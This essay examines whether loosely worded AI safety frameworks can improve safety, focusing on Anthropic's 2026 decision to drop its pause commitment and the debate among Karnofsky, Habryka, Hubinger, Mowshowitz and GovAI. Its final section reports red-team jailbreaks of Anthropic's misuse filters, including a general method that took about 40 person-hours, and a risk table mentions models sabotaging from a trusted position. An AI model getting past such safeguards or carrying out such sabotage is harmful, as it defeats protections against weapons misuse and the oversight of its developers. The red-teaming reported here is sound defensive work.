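# Can imprecise AI safety commitments produce better safety outcomes?

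## What makes a safety commitment imprecise, and what is claimed for it?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with building biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical systems. Developers write these documents themselves, and at first little besides reputation held them to what they wrote. Critics often call the wording vague, but some of the people who write it answer that looser wording can make models safer.

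METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. OpenAI followed within months and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Most of the other frameworks followed from a summit in Seoul that same month, where sixteen companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in France. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, including ten of the sixteen.

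The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model at all. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also leaves them some discretion. It uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times and allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change in public.

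### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks use if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a simple one for biological weapons. If a model can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, OpenAI must put a set of security controls in place. It must also have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model.

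OpenAI runs automated tests on a model and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the committee judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who make the final decision.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes two thresholds in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. An "enabling capability threshold" is the level of capability at which a model could make extreme harm possible without extra safeguards. A separate threshold determines whether the model is acceptable to deploy with those safeguards in place. Developers tend to describe the first in some detail but define the second with an adverb. For example, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the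 risk, and Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it.

The "then" part of a commitment can be even less precise. OpenAI's April 2025 framework described the trigger for a higher level, called Critical, in some detail but listed no safeguards for it. The company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified some. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework because its Astra model had come near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

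### Four properties that come apart

People who call a safety commitment vague may be objecting to its precision, strictness, bindingness or ease of revision. Precision is how exactly the text specifies what the developer must do, and strictness is how much it requires. Bindingness is what happens if the developer breaks the commitment, from embarrassment to a fine. Ease of revision is how readily the developer can change the text. The argument for imprecise commitments is only about precision, but both sides regularly cite evidence about the other three.

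A numerical limit can be lax. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that could help someone kill three hundred people falls outside that definition. OpenAI says it chose a high bar and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. For comparison, the British government's risk register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes at least 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

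A loosely worded duty can also be very hard to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate research, every leading developer present a "strong argument" that no user, even one with a powerful state behind them, becomes "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It gives no measure for either phrase. The previous version contained a similar demand. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the current version at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no plausible way to meet that earlier demand in the time available without pausing AI development or slowing it to much the same effect.

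A safety goal can be specific without being binding. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty combined. The goal was part of Anthropic's Roadmap, a public list of goals on which the company grades itself and which it describes as "not hard commitments". If Anthropic had missed the date, it would have had to explain why in its next Risk Report, the company's recurring public assessment of the danger from its models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished early, in October.

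A commitment can become more or less binding without any change in its wording. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate document to explain how its practices fit such laws, and describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them.

Readers most often overlook how easily a commitment can be revised. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It made four such revisions between April and July 2026. Larger revisions take longer. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, a year before its release. Small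 revisions can still matter. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, which made the standard easier to meet without changing its name.

### Where the wording gives way

An imprecise commitment leaves open what the developer must do, when it must act, or who judges whether it has complied. The most common device is an undefined adjective. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, allows public release of a model with dangerous capabilities once safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". DeepMind lists factors it will consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to deploy the model and what other public models can already do, but it doesn't say how much each factor counts or what level is acceptable.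 The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to OpenAI's equivalent phrase, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its safeguards sections state no level of assurance.

Permissive verbs also make commitments imprecise, though less visibly. DeepMind writes that its specific safeguards "may be determined" when a model reaches a threshold, which leaves the response undecided until then. Unlike most developers, Elon Musk's company xAI sets numerical limits, but METR quotes it as saying that these are thresholds and procedures it "may utilize".

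Commitments can also leave the verdict to the developer's discretion. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly from test scores and partly by "holistic judgment". Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" of whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals' models. DeepMind recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but also accepts a different level if, in its words, "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the higher security bar in the latest version but found that DeepMind relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

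Escape clauses let a developer relax a commitment in stated circumstances, usually because of what rivals do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. This procedure is fairly exact, but it leaves the public's eventual level of protection uncertain. METR suggested such a clause in 2023, provided that a developer using it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

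Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two scenarios, both of which depend on competitors. One is when it has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon match it. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". Such soft wording does not determine what a company will do. For example, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

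The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety limits defined relative to competitors' models can lead to "risk creep". If each developer measures its own model against what others have already released, the accepted level of risk can rise step by step without anyone choosing to raise it.

### Rules, standards and the case for imprecision

Lawyers have long described this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies the required conduct in advance. A standard, such as the duty to drive with care, states an aim and leaves its application to later judgment. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to AI regulation in *From Principles to Rules*, where they call standards "principles". A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test each model under a named protocol. They place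 principles and rules at opposite ends of a spectrum and expect the right point on it to differ between requirements and change over time.

Schuett and colleagues advise starting mostly with principles and tightening towards rules. Their advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to monitor closely how companies apply the principles. Their advice therefore supports loose wording only where someone outside the company monitors how it is applied, whereas under a voluntary framework the developer writes the principle, interprets it and often assesses its own compliance.

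The case for imprecision in safety frameworks consists of four arguments.

Exact wording encourages people to meet the letter of a requirement without serving its purpose. Stating the aim instead keeps them asking what would lower the risk.

Exact thresholds encourage gaming. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was chosen to track once people are rewarded for their results on it. If a slightly higher test score would trigger a costly delay, the people who run the test have a reason to keep the score down.

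The science of testing and safeguarding models is immature, so an exact commitment binds a developer to methods that are still guesses. Broader wording lets the developer replace a poor test with a better one and still keep its promise.

Flexible wording lets staff add a safeguard as soon as it works, without waiting for a formal amendment. Developers may also set bolder goals when missing one does not count as a breach.

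The objection to imprecise commitments is that outsiders cannot hold a developer accountable for a promise if they cannot tell whether the developer has kept it. Imprecise wording leaves that judgment to the developer, which has a financial interest in the answer.

### Who defends it and who disputes it

Most defenders of imprecise commitments write safety frameworks or have to work under them. Karnofsky, who makes the fullest case, came to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed, and that policies that "look frustratingly vague to many people can actually have a huge impact", at least in the right context. Anthropic calls fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, says that describing thresholds in words offers "important flexibility" while the field is young, and Google DeepMind defends "some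 level of subjective analysis" for the same reason. All of these companies would find looser wording more comfortable, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but does not refute them.

The critics are mostly outsiders who have tried to hold a company to the text of its commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP tied the company's hands. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Habryka argues that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition if they can change the commitment whenever they like. He is objecting to easy revision, and his objection would apply even if the text were exact.

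Karnofsky himself raises the worry that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, and calls it fair as far as it goes. In its strongest form, the worry does not assume any dishonesty. A framework matters most when a company has a finished model, rivals close behind and a lot of revenue at stake. Its staff must then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards suffice and whether rivals have already raised the background risk. They can find a defensible reading in the company's favour on each question, and a few such readings together can lead to a release that none of the staff would have approved a year earlier. Exact wording moves the decision to an earlier time, when the company has less to lose by being careful.

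Karnofsky replies that hard commitments also distort judgment. Under the old RSP he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But the old RSP had described the safeguards at issue, which were for future models, in little detail. The pressure came from how strict and binding the policy was, since an unwelcome finding would have led to a pause. He also expects the Roadmap to work better partly because its goals are "more specific and realistic" than the old ones. Much of what he defends is therefore exact goals with mild consequences rather than vague wording.

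## What happened when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause?

Anthropic put Karnofsky's approach into practice on 24 February 2026. It withdrew a promise to pause AI development when safeguards fell behind, and began publishing safety goals and risk assessments instead. This is the fullest real-world test so far of whether looser commitments can make models safer. But Anthropic also changed how strict and binding its policy was, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of making the policy less precise.

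### The promise to pause

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models in 2023 were at ASL-2, and more capable ones would need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3 and above. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model of a given level but could not yet meet that level's safeguards. Scaling means training more capable models, so the commitment covered development as well as release. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment.

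Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it had specified the required safeguards clearly only for the near future. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in significant detail and deliberately left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined. It had originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not publicly done so when it began treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model in May 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

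The policy also had an escape clause, which became broader over time. GovAI traces it to a narrow passage in the first version, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and GovAI concludes that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers took the pause to be binding.

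### What replaced it

For each of four kinds of capability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| What models could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
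| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make a similar argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
| Carry out sabotage, from a trusted position, that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
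| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of AI development, test models for bad behaviour, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

RAND, a research organisation, grades how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Level 4 would protect them from theft by states. Anthropic's old policy made this level a future requirement by referring to it in the ASL-4 security standard, while the new policy makes it a recommendation. GovAI also points out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

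Version 3.0 also dropped a near-term requirement that applied once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised to make an "affirmative case" at that point that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

Two promises to delay remained. The first, described earlier, applies if Anthropic has a clear lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic promised to match its rivals' overall safety and to delay its own models until it could. It also promised a "significant effort" to adopt any much better safeguard that a rival introduces at comparable cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

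The Roadmap is more specific than the old higher tiers were. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Another is to publish proposals for regulation that tightens as risks grow. The goals are non-binding and Anthropic may change them, although it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it could not reach it.

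Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must describe its models' capabilities, how they could cause a catastrophe and the safeguards in place, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. If Anthropic judges the danger from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

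Anthropic must have these reports reviewed externally only when a report covers a model that meets the threshold for automating research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish their criticisms. In February, Anthropic's models did not require such a review, but the company said it was already running pilots.

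### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic also said that the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to win support from other developers and governments, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could put the highest safeguards in place alone. It cited RAND's judgment that Level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

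Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem more quietly by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to satisfy, but it decided that this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Because the policy left these levels undefined, the company could have technically kept its promise while making it meaningless, and outsiders would have found that much harder to detect than an open withdrawal.

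Readers of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out a weakness in the collective action argument. One commenter quoted the first RSP, in which Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning by saying that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one. Another argued that a developer that keeps up with reckless rivals by moving as fast as they do is no longer the cautious developer whose place at the front was worth protecting. Anthropic's argument works only if the company uses its position in ways its rivals would not. GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real, but says that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation, and that its efforts appear to fall short of this.

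Karnofsky gives different reasons for the revision, writing that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. He says that neither a recent rise in danger nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it. By his account, a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wanted the policies to get companies to work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He aims for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", since he expects burdensome rules with modest benefits to provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

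He also doubts that a pause would have the effect its supporters want. Anthropic would probably become unable to show that a model was safe long before it could convince others that the model was dangerous. If it paused then, he expects it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, and has a private document on what they might be.

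Karnofsky believes that public goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner might post a faster time when chasing a personal best than when chasing a world record. Anthropic's ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks was of this kind. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and he thinks it would not have reached the same standard without something like the RSP. The ASL-4 goals, by contrast, felt "daunting and abstract". Staff could gamble on long shots, or they could improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

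Karnofsky argues that the threat of a pause contributed little to the earlier success. He thinks the pressure came mostly from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance and might have to answer to senior management. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to maintain that pressure under the Roadmap, though he grants that the prospect of having to stop training models is a stronger incentive.

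His account is plausible, but the ASL-3 work cannot confirm it. The staff who built those safeguards had both a public goal and a policy that called for a pause if they failed, so we can't tell how much each incentive contributed. A better test would be whether Anthropic meets a demanding Roadmap goal when missing it would bring nothing worse than embarrassment. Karnofsky himself calls the Roadmap's power an open question.

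### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Most critics were less concerned with the new policy's merits than with what Anthropic had led people to believe. Habryka says that, in a dozen or more conversations with employees, he was told Anthropic intended to secure its models against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He had warned them that the company could not achieve that level of security and would change the requirement before having to meet it. He says they dismissed his view, and some suggested that he lacked the expertise to judge.

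Those conversations were private, but a related exchange took place online in 2023, when a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the policy's second page, where the sentence about pausing is in bold, and called such criticism lazy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and adds that Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

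Hubinger replied that his critics were misusing the quotation. He had been answering a claim about what the text said, not about whether Anthropic might later change it, and the text did state the conditions. He added that people should now trust such policies less, because their value had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he considers extremely unlikely.

Habryka answered with the example of a website whose privacy policy promises never to share private messages. The owner scolds a worried user for not having read the policy, then changes it a week later, as its terms allow, and shares the messages. The owner described the policy accurately, but the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages. Similarly, Hubinger was right about the text, but his critics were asking what Anthropic would do.

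Some people at Anthropic have conceded part of the complaint. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. His colleague Drake Thomas went further, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. Thomas thought the Hubinger quotation was a poor example, but agreed that Anthropic and many of its staff, including himself, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgment that deserved criticism, and said that the RSP had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

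Karnofsky does not accept that the change betrayed a shared understanding. He says he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he asks for more detail about who promised what and who made important decisions because of those promises. That is a fair request, and there is little public evidence about those decisions. Habryka's account and Hubinger's posts show what employees told outsiders, but not how many people took jobs, gave support or held back criticism as a result.

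Mowshowitz is between the two camps. He thinks Anthropic acted honestly by announcing the change before the policy required a pause, rather than rewriting it just before a release. He also thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. Even Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both think a company that is right to break a promise still owes something for having made it.

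Karnofsky wishes people would judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so it restrains a company only if breaking it hurts the company. If observers agreed to forgive every well-argued revision, they would remove most of that penalty, along with most of the penalty for departing from the Roadmap, which relies on embarrassment alone.

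The exact wording of the old commitment did not bind Anthropic, but it let critics quote a sentence in bold type and show that the company had withdrawn it. The new policy has fewer such sentences. In a second post, *Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. An outsider who thinks a future argument is weak will be disagreeing with the company, which is much less damaging than evidence of a broken promise.

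The old wording was less exact than its defenders implied. Thomas describes the early versions as containing "huge decision-critical ambiguities", including about what a commitment meant in a document everyone expected to change. The change was therefore from a policy with one exact promise and many gaps to one with exact short-term goals and vaguer long-term standards.

### The options Anthropic had

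GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund came to view the change more favourably than most critics did. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied the new policy. They describe three courses Anthropic could have taken.

Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when its safeguards fell short, but it believed it would then have fallen behind and lost its influence on safety. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, but it would then have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. The third option was to drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. GovAI prefers this option because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company will not follow.

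The comparison is a persuasive argument against the second option. Karnofsky adds that invoking the clause would have taught other developers that they could scrap their own commitments as soon as these became inconvenient, without alarming anyone. But Anthropic had more than these three options. GovAI itself suggests that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. Anthropic could have adopted these measures while still dropping the commitment to pause. They are exact, binding and fairly easy to meet, so the difficulty of keeping the old promise does not explain why the company left them out.

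Karnofsky says that the Roadmap would have clashed with Anthropic's old policy, which included the commitment to pause, because staff would have had two incompatible plans for what to work on first. He considers Risk Reports less incompatible with that policy, but expects that the pressure he felt under it would have affected the people writing them too. Anthropic therefore did not strictly need to drop the commitment to get the benefits that GovAI attributes to Risk Reports, especially the information about internal models, although the threat of a pause might have made the reports less candid.

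GovAI still expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a pause commitment would face public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, but one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then releases the model will face less of both. GovAI worries about this less than other critics do, partly because it already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, raised the related concern that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly without any single moment that causes alarm.

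### The record since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the four revisions that followed version 3.0. Much of the effort went into the threshold for a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 had defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, issued on 2 April, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace of progress, which is harder to double because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress.

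By version 3.4, in July, there were two ways to cross the threshold. The first was for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for the pace of overall progress to double in a way that AI plausibly caused and that seemed likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic specified that the second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace steady. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

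These edits made the wording more exact, and the July clarification also narrowed the threshold by ruling out one situation in which someone might have judged it crossed. The same threshold helps determine when external review is required and when the two promises to delay apply, so an edit that makes it clearer can also narrow those commitments.

Other revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, more power to check the company's work, but reduced the number of employees guaranteed full access to its Risk Reports. Since version 3.2, in April, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public reports. It also replaced a version 3.0 rule that gave the full reports to all staff with regular clearance, which Anthropic had presented as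 a check on excessive redaction. Anthropic now promises full access to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest, citing the need to protect sensitive information as the company grows.

Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. By 2 April it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and completed an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to its log of policy updates. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. It completed the internal method for finding jailbreaks in October and took that goal off the Roadmap two weeks later, according to its *Previous goals*.

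This gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that staff will do the work without a threat to pause. The jailbreak goal is the best evidence because it required a result that Anthropic could have failed to achieve, while launching a project and writing a report are easier to guarantee. But Anthropic chose the goals, set the deadlines and judged the results, and none of the three goals required it to give up a profitable release.

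Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0. Karnofsky wrote at the time that an external review of the report was under way, although the policy did not require one. Anthropic's only earlier experience with external review was a partial trial covering one of its four main categories of risk. Karnofsky defended the policy's narrow review requirement by arguing that suitable reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the organisations that might do the work and could become donors to them.

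GovAI also feared that rivals would use Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. The evidence that this has happened is weak so far. OpenAI added its escape clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, and began rewriting its framework in 2026 because one of its own models was approaching a threshold.

The damage to Anthropic's reputation is easier to see. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic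 unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done. Their statement is evidence of lost trust, but only weak evidence of whether the company's models became more or less safe.

Anthropic's pause on general releases began twelve days later. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. The pause does not clearly contradict him, since Anthropic had already given up the general promise that would have required it. It is also narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered training as well as release, and the company can end it when it chooses. The pause had lasted five days by 5 December. Mowshowitz has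 pledged to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost to itself.

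## Does precise wording encourage box-ticking?

Karnofsky argues against the old RSP partly because of how he saw it affect daily work at Anthropic. He worries that people who have to meet an exact requirement will follow its wording and forget its purpose.

### How a list replaces its purpose

Suppose a developer wants to stop anyone from stealing a model. Its managers can't easily observe whether they have succeeded, since a good thief leaves no trace. The policy therefore lists measures that ought to help, such as a yearly audit or a limit on who can log in. Managers can check these measures, so they ask about them, and staff then spend more time on them and less on anything the policy leaves out. This makes the model safer if the measures are well chosen, but if the list omits something important, staff may finish every item and leave the model almost as easy to steal as before.

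This can happen even when everyone involved cares about security. Another problem is that staff who think a measure is pointless "may intensively try to meet its letter rather than its spirit", as Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He also points out that the most safety-minded employees often do the work such a policy creates, which can take them away from what should be their top priorities.

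Looser wording could help with misdirected effort, because staff could replace a poor measure with a better one. It less obviously helps with grudging compliance, because someone who resents a demand for "appropriate" security can meet it with almost anything, whereas skipping a required audit is a clear breach.

### Two examples from Anthropic

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had one part on security and another on misuse, and Karnofsky thinks they turned out differently.

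Anthropic wrote the security part mainly to protect its model weights. According to Karnofsky, it prompted a company-wide effort focused on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave the systems holding the weights. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, so a thief who can only copy them out slowly is more likely to get caught. The company also built up its security capacity faster than it otherwise would have, which he counts as a clear gain.

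He is less sure about the focus on protecting model weights. He still considers the data limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. He takes some of the blame, since he himself had stressed protecting weights before he appreciated how hard it is to keep them from the strongest attackers. His suspicion is informed by his experience as an insider, but he gives no figures on staffing or breaches to support it.

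Exact wording does not seem to have caused the problem. Anthropic's staff chose the data limits because they thought them promising, while disagreeing about what the standard required. Some believed the company had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard did not cover such insiders, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met this weaker requirement without the data limits. If the second group was right, staff put a great deal of work into a measure the standard did not require, and they might have realised this earlier if the standard had defined more exactly which attackers it covered.

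The misuse part required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks for a few dangerous purposes. Anthropic says this requirement led it to develop filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized these filters, known as Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of pressure from the RSP.

Building the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the live service and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decided which customers to exempt. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky doubts the company would have managed this without the RSP.

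This example counts against the box-ticking argument, because staff worked in earnest toward a clear and demanding goal. But they were given a goal rather than a list of steps, so they had to work out how to achieve it. Karnofsky describes the ASL-3 commitments as high-level, and part of his job was to advise teams on what meeting them involved. Staff understood the goal of one of the two parts of ASL-3 in different ways, and that part caused more trouble.

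Anthropic also had to explain its decisions. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who helped write it, found that gathering the evidence in one place showed where the safeguards were weakest. Since then, he says, colleagues considering a change to the filters have often remarked that they would have to explain it in the next update. That gives them a reason to think about what a change would do, even when no rule forbids the change.

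Karnofsky remains unsure whether the filters were worth the effort. Strong protection on a few subjects may be worth less than moderate protection on many, and the researchers might have had more useful work to do. These doubts are about whether Anthropic picked the right goal, and vaguer wording would not have settled them.

### Do the filters stop serious attackers?

Habryka suspects that Anthropic met its standard without achieving much. In February 2026, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that about ten hours of effort would defeat the safeguards on almost any model. He argued that the safeguards would hardly slow down anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon, because the rest of the work would take far longer. He thought it at least 75 per cent likely that jailbreaking would remain no more than a moderate obstacle. He added that he had thought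 about the subject for perhaps five hours and might be wrong.

His main example turned out to be weak because it involved sarin, a chemical weapon, and a footnote in Anthropic's announcement had limited the ASL-3 protections at that time to biological weapons. A member of the team behind the test conceded this, but reported that the team had later got past the biological filters too, using a general method that took around 40 person-hours. The team told Anthropic, which fixed the flaw.

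The estimates also depend on what counts as a jailbreak. Habryka's estimate of ten hours was for getting the answer to one particular question. A universal jailbreak, which works on any question, is much harder to find, and he acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute took many months to find one. Another commenter argued that an attacker who has to send many failed requests before one succeeds is much easier to catch.

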